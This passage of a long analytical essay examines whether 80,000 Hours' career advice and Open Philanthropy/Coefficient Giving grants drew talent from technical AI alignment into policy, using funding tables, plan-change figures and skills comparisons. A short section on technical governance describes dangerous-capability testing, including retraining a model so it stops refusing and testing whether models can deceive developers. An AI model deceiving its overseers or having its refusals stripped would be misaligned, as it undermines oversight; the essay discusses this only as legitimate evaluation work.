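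Other reasons concerned what alignment research could not do by itself. Good policy could help with risks besides misaligned AI, such as catastrophic misuse, permanent totalitarian rule or the suffering of digital minds. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible, though very uncertain, that these risks made up most of the danger. Policy might also give technical researchers more time. And 80,000 Hours found it increasingly plausible that getting a technical solution adopted would require policy, as Locke had told Levin in 2022.

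The reason most relevant to diversion was growing enthusiasm for technical AI governance. 80,000 Hours said it knew of many people "with technical talent and track records" who were choosing governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there. Some of them may well have been alignment researchers, or could have become good ones. But they had made their choice before the ranking changed, so the new ranking can't have caused it. To some extent 80,000 Hours was following its readers, although the announcement presumably encouraged others to choose governance too.

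None of these reasons was that technical research had become less useful. 80,000 Hours still called technical research extremely valuable and said it "will easily be many people's best option" if they were a good fit. It also described the boundary between the fields as blurry, and it didn't say how far ahead policy was. If policy were, say, 20% more valuable for a typical person, someone twice as good at research as at policy would still do about two-thirds more good in research. So the change at the top of the list should have made no difference for most people with an unusual talent for alignment.

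Readers may not have taken in the caveat, since a numbered list is easier to remember than a paragraph on personal fit. In its 2017 review, 80,000 Hours reported as a problem that people misunderstood its views on career capital (the skills and connections that help someone later) and were choosing options it didn't always agree with. The footnote naming Open Philanthropy as 80,000 Hours' largest funder was probably even easier to miss, though it was next to a link to Open Philanthropy's post on the people it wanted in AI governance.

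When technical safety had a few dozen researchers, 80,000 Hours recommended policy careers, sometimes to people with strong technical skills, but it didn't rank policy above alignment. By the time it did, the technical field was many times larger.

### The turn to AGI

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its podcast and website had also covered many other topics. It now planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and to apply stricter standards when listing non-AI jobs on its job board. Its main reasons were that AGI might arrive soon and that there was still a chance to influence it before laws and norms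 became fixed.

This didn't put policy ahead of alignment, although the point about laws and norms supports policy more than alignment. The fields likely to lose people were those outside AI. 80,000 Hours said that other areas would become more neglected, and suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. If a student who would have worked on malaria goes into AI policy instead, there may be good reasons to regret it, but alignment is no worse off. The worry about diversion makes most sense when both fields recruit from a fixed group of people who already care about AI, and the new strategy was meant to enlarge that group.

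In its strategy statement, 80,000 Hours (2026) described its audience as English speakers, typically aged 18 to 45, with unusual ability and an interest in doing good impartially. It estimated that only a few thousand people were working to make advanced AI go well.

80,000 Hours had stopped numbering its recommendations by June 2026. Its *Top career paths* offers more than 20 guides and labels six of them a "key bottleneck": AI safety fieldbuilding, grantmaking, biosecurity, US electoral politics, scaling organisations and technical governance. The list also includes AI safety technical research, AI policy research, congressional staffing and AI policy in the US government, all without the label. 80,000 Hours advises readers to start with a broad list of high-impact options and choose by personal fit.

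On this list, standard alignment research and standard policy research rank equally. Technical governance is the labelled path most likely to draw people away from alignment, since it needs some of the same expertise. Fieldbuilding, which means recruiting, training and connecting people who work on AI safety, might draw some too. 80,000 Hours introduced Aaron Gertler's 2026 guide to fieldbuilding on *Narrations*, its podcast of articles read aloud, as a path that "may actually have more impact" than research or policy. A researcher who leaves alignment to train others could still increase the number of people working on it.

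Government work had different requirements. In *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours warns that political and relationship-building skills matter as much as expertise, and that most federal roles require US citizenship. It asks readers to think honestly about whether they would thrive in Washington's political culture, and many good alignment researchers presumably would not.

Over the whole period, 80,000 Hours wrote fairly similar amounts about the two fields. In August 2026 its archive, *All our research*, had 99 items under AI policy and 82 under AI safety technical research. Brief news items and long guides count equally in these totals, so they are only a rough indication of emphasis, but they suggest that the organisation had not given up on alignment.

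### What the advice caused

The best available figures on what people did come from the end of 2017. At the time, 80,000 Hours judged itself mainly by "significant plan changes". It counted a change when someone reported switching plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. It gave the largest changes higher ratings, and in 2017 it recorded 50 changes rated 10, up from 19 in 2016.

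Technical AI safety was 80,000 Hours' largest focus in 2017. According to its *Annual review December 2017* (2017), more than 15 people at graduate school were aiming to do technical safety research because of 80,000 Hours, often at leading laboratories. They were typically in their early or mid twenties, had studied a quantitative subject, and found its articles more concrete about what to do next than anything else they had read. The review also describes about five people who had turned towards AI policy or strategy. Two already worked in government. Three were at top universities, and two of them had decided on doctorates in law and political science.

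Even if all five would otherwise have become alignment researchers, which is unlikely given their backgrounds, 80,000 Hours would have sent three people into alignment for each one it diverted to policy. Some of the 15 would no doubt have entered alignment without the advice, and some of the five would have entered policy without it. If those shares are equal, the ratio is still three to one. On these numbers, 80,000 Hours' advice in 2017 was a clear gain for alignment.

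The 2017 count came too early to show much about the effect of Brundage's guide, though. 80,000 Hours found that people who made a large plan change usually did so about two years after first visiting its website. Most of the people it counted in 2017 had started reading in about 2015. The guide's full effect would have appeared around 2019, and the full effect of the case for US policy around 2021.

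By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) had recorded 133 plan changes rated 10 and 20 rated 100 over its whole history, but its review sorts them only by rating and year, not by career. The review describes two people who went into AI policy. Cullen had been planning on corporate, environmental or prison law before an adviser suggested AI policy, and Michael Page had been a lawyer who gave away part of his earnings. Neither seems to have been a likely alignment researcher. But 80,000 Hours chose these cases as examples of its success, and would have had little reason to include a promising alignment researcher who had become a mediocre policy analyst.

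More recent reports count job placements. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations for its *Half-year update* on late 2025 and learned of about 181 new placements through its job board. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, the board supplied about 21% of the top candidates. Its headhunters also produced 647 "strong new leads", people whom a hiring manager contacted and hadn't known about before. These figures are stronger evidence of influence than plan changes because much of the information came from employers rather than advisees. But 80,000 Hours didn't say how many of the jobs were in policy and how many in alignment, or what the people who took them would have done instead.

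Surveys of effective altruists also don't show whether 80,000 Hours steered mathematicians from alignment to policy once they had joined the community. They do show that it had a great deal of influence over who joined. A quarter of those who first got involved in 2018 said they had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, up from 9% in 2016. In a review of its work from 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that the 2024 survey had again found it highly influential in getting people involved.

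### Why people's own accounts are weak evidence

People who say that 80,000 Hours changed their career are guessing what they would have done without it. They may give the adviser too much credit out of gratitude, or because they remember the conversation just before the decision and forget the friends, books and conferences that led up to it. Several organisations can also each take credit for the same person. 80,000 Hours knew this and tried to correct for it by discounting a plan change for the chance that the person would have made it anyway, and for the chance that they would have made an equally good one later. The discount could be 80% or more, or 20% or less.

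The size of that discount is largely a matter of judgement. With an 80% discount, 80,000 Hours would be credited with three of its 15 technical researchers, and with a 20% discount, twelve. Page estimated that 80,000 Hours had got him into direct work two years sooner.

More seriously, the rating system was badly suited to detecting whether people had been diverted from alignment research into policy. 80,000 Hours generally gave a rating of 10 or more when it had played an important role in moving someone into one of its "priority paths", which included both technical safety research and AI policy. If a student gave up plans for alignment research and went into policy, 80,000 Hours might have recorded a success, a small improvement, or nothing. It would have recorded a loss only if it thought the student had made a mistake. It began tracking harmful plan changes in 2018 and reported five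 in total, but admitted that it had probably missed many.

People 80,000 Hours never spoke to are even harder to account for. In September 2017, about 163,000 people visited its website and 3,042 of them spent at least five minutes on a career or problem guide, while it coached 41 people. A mathematician who read Brundage's guide, applied to a policy school and never wrote to 80,000 Hours would not appear in any of its counts. By 2026 it also considered language models part of its audience if they served that audience, so some people may now follow its advice without knowing where it came from.

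80,000 Hours could probably have tested better than anyone else whether policy careers drew people away from alignment research. Applicants wrote out their career plans before a call, and 80,000 Hours often kept in touch with them afterwards. It could have counted how many arrived intending to do technical research and later worked in policy, and how many went the other way. In 2018 it had 3,800 sign-ups for its waiting list and advised 217 people, so it could also have compared those it advised with similar applicants it had no time for. But it picked the people it thought it could help most, so the two groups may not have been equally promising. Choosing at random among equally strong applicants would have avoided this problem. No such comparison seems to be public. When asked about its cost-effectiveness, 80,000 Hours replied that much of the data it used contained personal details or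 came from analyses it couldn't share.

### Encouraging the right number of people

Career advice can recommend the right field and still be miscalibrated, if it encourages many people who have little chance of getting a job there or misleads them about how much time they have. The 2025 strategy is open to criticism on both grounds. 80,000 Hours' announcement referred to "AGI by 2030" until January 2026, when the organization changed the phrase to "within the next decade" and explained that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. Someone who dropped a doctorate in 2025 to take the first available job in AI safety might reasonably have wanted to know the later estimate before deciding.

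In the survey for late 2025, employers also told 80,000 Hours that its job board was sending them more low-quality candidates than in 2024. They were still satisfied, with a median score of 8 out of 10, and the board still supplied a good share of their best applicants. The extra applicants may have been the most harmed, by spending months applying for jobs they were unlikely to get. 80,000 Hours did say in 2025 that not everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI, but in the same announcement it said that most of the best opportunities were now in AI.

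Such over-encouragement harms alignment in a different way from diversion. A weak applicant for a policy job was probably never going to be a good alignment researcher, but a strong student who sees hundreds of people competing for a few research posts may conclude that alignment doesn't need anyone else and take a policy job that is easier to get.

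## Where funders put their money

Career guides can recommend AI policy, but someone has to pay people to work in it, and the field had hardly any employers in 2017. A large grant can change that within a year or two by paying for salaried posts at an institution that graduates have heard of. Smaller grants go to individuals. Coefficient Giving offers fellowships, scholarships and money for "career development and transition", so it sometimes pays people directly to change fields.

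Grants can also influence people who never apply for them. A student who sees a funder commit tens of millions of dollars to a policy institute may conclude that well-informed people think policy is important and that the field will have jobs for years. Open Philanthropy's choices mattered most because no other philanthropic funder of AI safety was nearly as large.

### The grant that founded CSET

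In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start CSET, a think tank whose researchers later testified to Congress on chip exports. That averages $11 million a year, compared with perhaps $6.6 million spent by the whole AI safety field in 2016. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* also gives the $55 million figure.

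Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the reasoning. Open Philanthropy thought that national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and could make an arms race worse. It expected demands for government action on AI to grow, and wanted officials to have good advice when that happened. But it worried that useful advice might not be possible yet, because nobody understood the risks of advanced AI well, and that drawing officials' attention to AI might lead to harmful early regulation.

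Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.92 million, brought the total to $101.92 million. CSET announced a $42 million increase and total funding of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The totals are consistent, but the $42 million doesn't match either 2021 grant or their sum.

Campos and Schiff's chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* puts Open Philanthropy's grants for work on extreme AI risks at $330 million by 2023. If that figure includes all three CSET grants in full, CSET, a policy institute, had received about 31% of the money. Another 9% was a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which some critics think mainly helped to make AI more capable. A few large grants therefore account for much of Open Philanthropy's spending in this area in those years, and a single grant can make a year's funding look devoted to policy.

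### Technical work, governance and training

Open Philanthropy's technical grants are easier to follow, though published totals differ. For *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a forum user spent a few hours in October 2024 sorting the grants in its public database, mostly by name. The analysis found $28 million for technical safety so far that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's own figures for 2024 are higher, at roughly $50 million in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* and $46 million in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The forum user counted before the year had ended, and the database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's funds. Open Philanthropy also warned that the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of its work.

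A wider total, from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), combines technical safety with security and fieldbuilding.

| Year | Technical safety, the funder's figure | Technical safety without evaluations, from the database | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | $62.1 million | – |
| 2023 | – | $43.4 million | – |
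| 2024 | $46 million | $10.8 million (projected) | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | – | $351 million |
| 2026 | – | – | over $1 billion (expected) |

The table has no column for governance because no yearly totals seem to be public. Subtraction doesn't give a reliable estimate either. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025, which is $49 million more than the wider total for that year. But the bulletin counted only published grants from two funds whose boundaries may not match the table's categories, so the $49 million could be far from what governance received.

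Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its governance grants after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its governance team issued its first open call for proposals in 2024, on six subjects. A later call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, closed in January 2026 and typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, enough to pay for anything from one or two researchers to a small institute.

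Funding for training is hard to assign to either policy or alignment. If the two sets of figures in the table use the same definitions, security and fieldbuilding together received about $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025, more than technical research did in either year. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists technical alignment, governance, information security and economics among the fields the funder wanted to strengthen. One of Open Philanthropy's early training grants, $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that later became MATS, helped alignment a great deal. MATS had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff for its first cohort. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, most of whom do technical work.

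### The fall in technical funding

Technical funding, excluding evaluations, fell by 83% between 2022 and 2024, while governance grants grew. These trends are the most obvious evidence for the claim that money moved from alignment to policy.

The split between technical and policy funding depends heavily on how evaluations are classified. Open Philanthropy spent about $25 million in 2024 on better tests of what AI agents can do. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic used some of these tests to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with creating a pandemic. Designing such a test takes technical skill, but the test makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the result. The forum user who sorted the database feared that this money would help people understand very well when dangerous systems emerge, but wouldn't stop anyone from building them. Most headcounts,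 though, count people who design evaluations as working in technical safety, so by their definitions a programmer paid to design them hasn't left the field for policy.

Looking back on 2024, Open Philanthropy said that its technical spending had been "too slow" and gave two main reasons, neither of which was policy work. It had struggled to hire qualified senior staff, and disappointment with its earlier technical grants had made it slow to notice that more capable models were making safety experiments more useful. From November 2022, Ajeya Cotra was the only person there working mainly on grants for technical research. When she moved to other work in 2024, a search for an experienced outsider failed, and Peter Favaloro took over late that year. Favaloro agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back technical funding, but said the team had also looked for opportunities it was missing and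 found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

These are the funder's explanations of its own failure, and they could be incomplete. A foundation that can't hire enough technical grantmakers but has a working governance team will tend to spend more on governance, whatever it thinks of the two fields. Even so, nothing in this account suggests that technical applicants missed out on funding because Open Philanthropy had given the money to a think tank.

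In its 2025 call for technical proposals, Open Philanthropy promised at least $40 million over a few months, and possibly much more. Its technical giving for the year reached $157 million, in more than 200 grants. The call accounts for only part of that, but Coefficient Giving says it helped technical giving more than triple. By early 2025 the technical team thought progress depended mainly on money and talent, and no longer on finding useful research directions.

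Growth accelerated again in 2026. As late as March, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. But in August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which is more than all its technical giving in 2025 and nearly three times CSET's founding grant. Another $10 million will help the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If large grants attract talented people partly through prestige, these grants should attract them to alignment.

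### Other donors, companies and governments

The bulletin's estimates for 2026 include several other large sources of money, though some dollars appear twice because one funder may give through another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
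| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the funding the bulletin lists falls from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to just over half in 2026. This matters for anyone who blames a single funder, because alignment researchers whom Coefficient Giving turns away in 2026 have more alternatives than the few that existed in 2023.

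The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the main company-linked donor on the list. Its $250 million is a guess based on grants announced so far, and only part of it will pay for alignment, because the programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Schmidt Sciences, a smaller donor funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to academic safety research through 27 grants in 2025.

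A commenter on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* roughly estimated that AI companies contributed about $30 million in 2024 and the US National Science Foundation about $5 million, but noted that the total ignored uncertainty. Lists of grants omit much of what companies spend on alignment research, because companies can hire researchers directly. Philanthropists also sometimes pay for technical work that governments use. Open Philanthropy, for example, funded a group whose software engineers designed evaluations for Britain's AI Security Institute.

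John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote in 2023 that he would rather have no funding than public funding. He thought that a field's typical researchers, rather than its best, determine which work it admires. He predicted that if a government spent $100 billion on alignment, people with useless projects would soon make up more than 90% of the field and would then decide who got the next grants. Cancer research can withstand such an influx because clinical trials eventually show which drugs work, but alignment has no comparable test. Another commenter replied that France had paid for many permanent academic posts and won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, compared with 15 for the United States. Wentworth's argument is a reason not to assume that more funding produces proportionally more useful researchers, but it applies less to experimental safety work, where researchers can often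 tell fairly soon whether a method works.

### Was alignment short of money?

Wentworth had raised the subject in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), where he argued that alignment was short of private money. For years, grantmakers had told him that they had more money than good people and projects to fund. He wrote that this had reversed within a month or two. One grant round had attracted far more promising applications than it could pay for, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave small grants and was supporting Wentworth himself, could no longer fund everything it wanted to. He concluded that grants to train or recruit beginners now made much less sense. He noted that he wasn't a grantmaker and was mostly passing on what he had heard.

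One commenter's plausible explanation is that people drawn in by grants from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX applied elsewhere after it collapsed in November 2022. By this account, FTX had financed a large programme of grants with a low bar for applicants, and this money, along with the promise of more, had encouraged many people to start projects or join the field. After the collapse, some promised grants never arrived. If this account is right, the grants moved people quickly and then left some of them without support.

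Others thought alignment was short of grantmakers instead. Staff at Open Philanthropy had told one commenter that they lacked qualified people to hand out money fast enough. Someone else pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also raised its bar for grants after FTX's collapse because less money was available overall, as a funder would if money really were limited. Some funders could have been short of grantmakers and others short of money. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants worth over $70 million, an average of roughly $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 worth about $5 million, an average of roughly $38,000. Since a small grant can take about as much work to assess as a large one, a funder with few staff will favour established organisations, and a promising individual may get nothing even when there is plenty of money.

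It made little difference to a young researcher whether a grant was rejected because the funder lacked money or because a grantmaker lacked time, since either way there was no salary. But cutting policy grants would have addressed only the lack of money, unless the people running those grants could also have worked as technical grantmakers.

The argument about grantmakers continued after funding grew. In a discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a commenter complained that organisations appeal desperately for staff and then reject thousands of very smart applicants, and claimed to know five organisations that could absorb another $10 million at once. Coefficient Giving still says that staff time is the main limit on its growth. It competes for some recruits with AI companies, where they could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work, so grantmaking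 takes some of the same people as research. Trevor Levin, who wrote the 2022 appeal for more technical researchers, is one of its grantmakers.

Small grants remained scarce. According to EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026. CSET's first grant alone was larger. The comparison is slightly unfair because the fund was meant to support individuals and new projects, but the people doing that work were the most likely to leave alignment if nobody paid them. The fund's successor started with about $1 million and hoped to raise much more.

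### Too technical, or too academic?

Wentworth wanted more money for alignment, but Campos and Schiff found philanthropy on extreme AI risks "unusually focused on technical, rather than social issues". They trace this to early research groups such as MIRI, which treated AI risk as a set of technical problems for researchers to solve. Campaigners for animal welfare and against climate change treated their causes as social problems from early on and built mass movements. People worried about AI had no movement that large and depended on a few rich donors.

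Campos and Schiff's description of the movement as "unusually technical" can be accurate even though 31% of Open Philanthropy's AI grants went to CSET, because they compare the movement's ideas and methods with those of other movements and don't divide its budget between alignment and policy. CSET also fits their description of a movement run by experts, since it was an elite institution that gave expert advice to officials. They also say that much of the attention shifted to policy after ChatGPT, so "unusually technical" describes the field's origins better than its grants in 2024.

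Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, argued in 2025 that too much of the money for governance paid for research and too little for people who would persuade politicians. He estimated that there were 3.6 researchers for every advocate, a figure Segerie later cited. He looked through the public websites of American organisations that worked on AI governance and sorted their staff by job title, checking some on LinkedIn. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and staff in government relations, communications or public engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups and counted part-time workers as fractions, which gave him 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates.

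The count seems good enough for his purpose. He left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and the ten at his own organisation. Adding Epoch's staff as researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0, and adding his own as advocates would lower it to 3.1. He also allowed for researchers who do some advocacy, which lowered the ratio to almost three. Outsiders cannot easily check his classifications, because he kept the list private to protect groups that avoid publicity. He also had an interest in the conclusion, since most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund his organisation and its staff were likely to lose their jobs.

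Green-Lowe compared governance research to surveying a building site. A surveyor makes a thousand builders more productive but does little for two, and he argued that a field with few advocates likewise gains little from more research. Some of this research overlaps with technical safety. He described Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models for deception, as doing governance research, though many people would class it as technical. He did not object to funding alignment, and he wanted governance researchers, not alignment researchers, to become advocates.

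If he was right about the ratio, his complaint gives some support to the worry that policy careers drew talent away from alignment research. Funders had paid for a couple of hundred governance research posts in the United States alone. Governance research involves long hours of reading and writing, so it is closer to alignment research than lobbying is and would have appealed more to a thoughtful mathematician.

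### From grants to careers

Whether a policy grant takes talent from alignment research depends on whom the funded institution hires. CSET's founding team included Jason Matheny, who had directed the American intelligence agencies' research organisation; a CIA analyst of Chinese technology; a former chief judge of a military appeals court; and two specialists in cyber policy. Dewey Murdick, its director of data science, had perhaps the most relevant technical background. None of them seems to have been a likely alignment researcher in 2019. Open Philanthropy's later list of the kinds of people it wanted in AI governance also included people with skills that alignment researchers don't need.

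CSET later grew to more than 50 full-time staff, and because it relies heavily on data, some of its younger employees could presumably program well. If one in ten could have done alignment research, that would be five people, a noticeable number compared with the 37 full-time safety researchers outside MIRI in 2018. But that assumes all five wanted to work on alignment and could have found a job doing it, and in its announcement CSET describes its former staff mostly as officials in the White House, Congress and other parts of government. CSET also gave grants for foundational research, and a commenter on Wentworth's post recommended these grants as a source of money for professors working on AI safety.

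The $55 million for CSET probably took little away from alignment research in 2019, because withholding it would not have produced fifty alignment researchers or the supervisors they needed. Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of talent and a lack of clarity about what to do limited its AI grants in its early years, and Wentworth's grantmakers had money left over until 2023.

The claim that policy drew talent away from alignment is harder to dismiss for 2023 and 2024. Someone able to do either kind of work could have been rejected for an alignment grant and then taken a governance fellowship funded by a growing budget. Without the fellowship, that person might well have taken an ordinary software job or joined an AI company to make its models more capable. In that case, alignment lost them because it had too few grants, even though policy would appear to be the cause, and the fellowship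 at least kept someone who cared about AI risk working on it. There seems to be no public record of where rejected applicants went next, so the number of these cases is unknown.

By 2026, the claim that alignment research lacked the grants to employ more people was much less convincing. Coefficient Giving said there were more promising projects than people to work on them, although experienced mentors were still scarce. An able researcher who chose policy in 2024 may not have left a funded alignment post empty, but one who chooses it now is more likely to leave one.

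## Whether the two fields needed the same people

A policy career takes someone away from alignment research only if that person could have done the research. Supporters of policy work often reply that few people in policy could have. On this view, the two jobs require such different abilities that policy organisations could hire hundreds of people with little effect on alignment research.

### The reply from skills

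Alignment research requires skill in mathematics or machine learning engineering, and a willingness to spend months on a problem without knowing whether the approach will work. Policy work requires clear writing, negotiation, knowledge of law or of how a government department makes decisions, and often citizenship of the right country. People who are excellent at one can be bad at the other. A theorist who loves working on proofs may dread a week of meetings about one definition in a bill, and a congressional aide who enjoys those meetings may not have studied mathematics since school.

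People who can do both alignment research and policy work well are rarer than one might expect. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the people who worry about AI could do good alignment research and 10% could do good policy work. If the two abilities were unrelated, only one person in 200 would have both. Policy organizations could hire 100 people who were good at policy work, and about five of them would also be capable of good alignment research. Some of those five would have preferred policy anyway, and some would not have found anyone to supervise their research.

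The abilities are surely related, since reading quickly and thinking clearly help in both kinds of work. If good policy workers were four times as likely as the average person in the group to be capable of alignment research, the five would become 20. A much higher number is hard to justify. The high case in the formula for researchers lost set this share, *c*, at one half. With the percentages above, that would require every capable alignment researcher to also be good at policy, which is hard to believe. A share of one half is plausible only if advisers and funders mainly swayed people with technical training, as Brundage's 2017 guide may have done by praising moves from AI into policy.

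Citizenship rules further reduce the overlap for government jobs. A French or Indian mathematician living in Berkeley could have joined an alignment nonprofit but not most US federal agencies. However, mathematicians would have been most likely to apply to think tanks and university institutes, which usually have no such rule.

The claim about patience is the weakest part of the reply. A governance researcher may wait years to learn whether a report changed anything, and often never finds out. Someone who can put up with that has one of the rarer qualities alignment research needs.

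### The 2023 exchange on outreach

The same argument came up on LessWrong in mid-2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, Ras1513 (2023) asked why people worried about AI had not spent years preparing to persuade the public and politicians. Ras1513 thought that training a generation of people and placing them in key policy jobs would probably have been much easier than training alignment researchers.

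One commenter named four people and asked whether each could have done better. Rohin Shah had finished a doctorate, started an alignment newsletter and joined DeepMind. Rob Miles had run a YouTube channel since 2017, Jason Matheny had founded CSET, and Kelsey Piper had written for the news site Vox since 2018. The commenter asked whether the field should instead have "diverted some purely technical researchers", most of them "computer science nerds with no particular talent at talking to people", to plan a media campaign. Any such plan would also have become outdated every couple of years, because nobody knew in advance which policies to ask for.

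Ras1513 wished the community had done far more persuasion, but agreed that pulling qualified alignment researchers off their research to do it would have been senseless.

A reply apparently written by Shah also fits the argument. He had expected alignment to become a mainstream subject, but he didn't think he could do much to improve the public debate because he was not as persuasive a writer as people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. He preferred detailed conversations with people making important decisions, and this was a major reason he chose to work at an industry laboratory. There he could influence decisions without giving up research.

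Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and posts as Dan H, had made the opposite choice. He expected a flood of interest in AI risk, and in 2022 he cut his technical work substantially to write for wider audiences. He ran a competition for arguments about AI risk, and when the entries disappointed him he began writing an overview of catastrophic risks himself, followed by a textbook. One of his papers explained to machine learning researchers how their work might affect the risk of catastrophe, and someone without technical training would have struggled to write it. But he said his organisation now needed money to hire a writer.

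A few people in one thread can't tell us how common Hendrycks's combination of abilities was. They were also talking mostly about outreach, which depends more on charm than many policy jobs do. Shyness is no more of an obstacle to writing governance reports than to working in a laboratory.

### Two tasks in technical AI governance

The argument that the two fields needed different skills is much weaker for technical AI governance. Two of its main tasks, testing models and tracking chips, draw on quite different people from each other.

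Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Testers first have to decide what counts as help, since a model that repeats a textbook adds little. They then design tasks they can score, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and compare how well people do with and without the model. They also have to get the model's best performance by giving it tools, rewording the instructions or retraining it so that it stops refusing. Otherwise a low score may only reflect poor testing. Finally, someone has to decide what score should delay a release.

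Apart from the biology and the final decision, this work is mostly programming, machine learning and careful experiments, which empirical alignment researchers do every day. Testing whether a model can deceive its own developers is almost indistinguishable from alignment research. According to 80,000 Hours, the Alignment Research Center, an alignment organisation, was already doing such work in early 2023, when it tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous abilities before their release. The companies took part voluntarily, but 80,000 Hours thought that laws might later require such tests, and that governments would need outside auditors because they often lack the expertise.

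Finding out where AI chips are is a different sort of problem. A country that restricts chip exports wants to know whether a buyer has quietly shipped the chips on to somebody else. One approach is for a server at a known location to send each chip a question that changes every time. The chip signs its answer with a secret key built into the hardware, so another machine can't answer for it, and the server times the exchange. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and *v* is the speed of light, then

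**distance ≤ v × t / 2**

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but nothing can make it seem nearer. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

The hard parts of tracking chips are protecting the cryptographic key from a well-funded owner with physical access to the chip, and writing an export rule for what happens when a chip stops responding. This work requires chip designers, cryptographers, security engineers and export lawyers. Few of them would otherwise have gone into alignment research, although a good cryptographer could probably have learned it. A government that hires 50 people to track chips may therefore take very few people away from alignment research, while one that hires 50 people to test models is recruiting from much the same group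 as the alignment teams.

### What researchers and funders said policy needed

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that governments were writing rules nobody yet knew how to carry out. They compared what policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China required with what researchers could do. They presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning, so their audience was the technical researchers they hoped to recruit.

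The EU's AI Act, for instance, applies extra rules to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ computational operations to train, and developers must notify the European Commission when they build one. But Reuel and colleagues found that no method existed to verify whether somebody was training a large model. One proposed solution was chips that limit or report the number of computations they perform. The Act also requires developers to test these models with methods "reflecting the state of the art". But no tests existed for a wide range of risks, and researchers were unsure whether the existing tests measured the right thing.

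American rules had a similar problem. An October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report how they protected their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Researchers had suggested marking the weights so that investigators could trace a leak, but the method wasn't ready for use.

Reuel and colleagues wanted more research on these gaps and more technical people inside government to explain what AI systems can do, decide which systems count as high-risk, and check whether companies comply. Without such people, badly designed rules might burden researchers and favour large companies over small ones. Reuel and colleagues also thought technical fixes would not be enough, and wanted legal and political experts to work alongside the researchers.

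The paper is good evidence that governance needed technical people, but weaker evidence that it needed *alignment* researchers. Several of the gaps concern privacy, fairness and the origin of training data, and many computer scientists who have never worked on alignment could help with those. A researcher could also work on better tests of dangerous models without leaving a university, and by most definitions would still be working in technical safety.

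Open Philanthropy wanted some technical people in governance too. In *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*, Hazell (2023) described 12 kinds of people he hoped would enter the field, drawing partly on conversations with many governance experts. The table sorts the 12 profiles by how close they seem to alignment research.

| Closeness to alignment research | Kinds of people |
|---|---|
| Close | A machine learning researcher moving into evaluations, threat assessment or AI control |
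| Technical, with different training | A hardware engineer from a chip or cloud company; an information security specialist |
| Mostly other skills | An experienced manager; a Washington policy professional; a lawyer; a national security expert; an academic who could found a governance institute; a biologist; a writer suited to journalism; an economist; an expert on technical standards |

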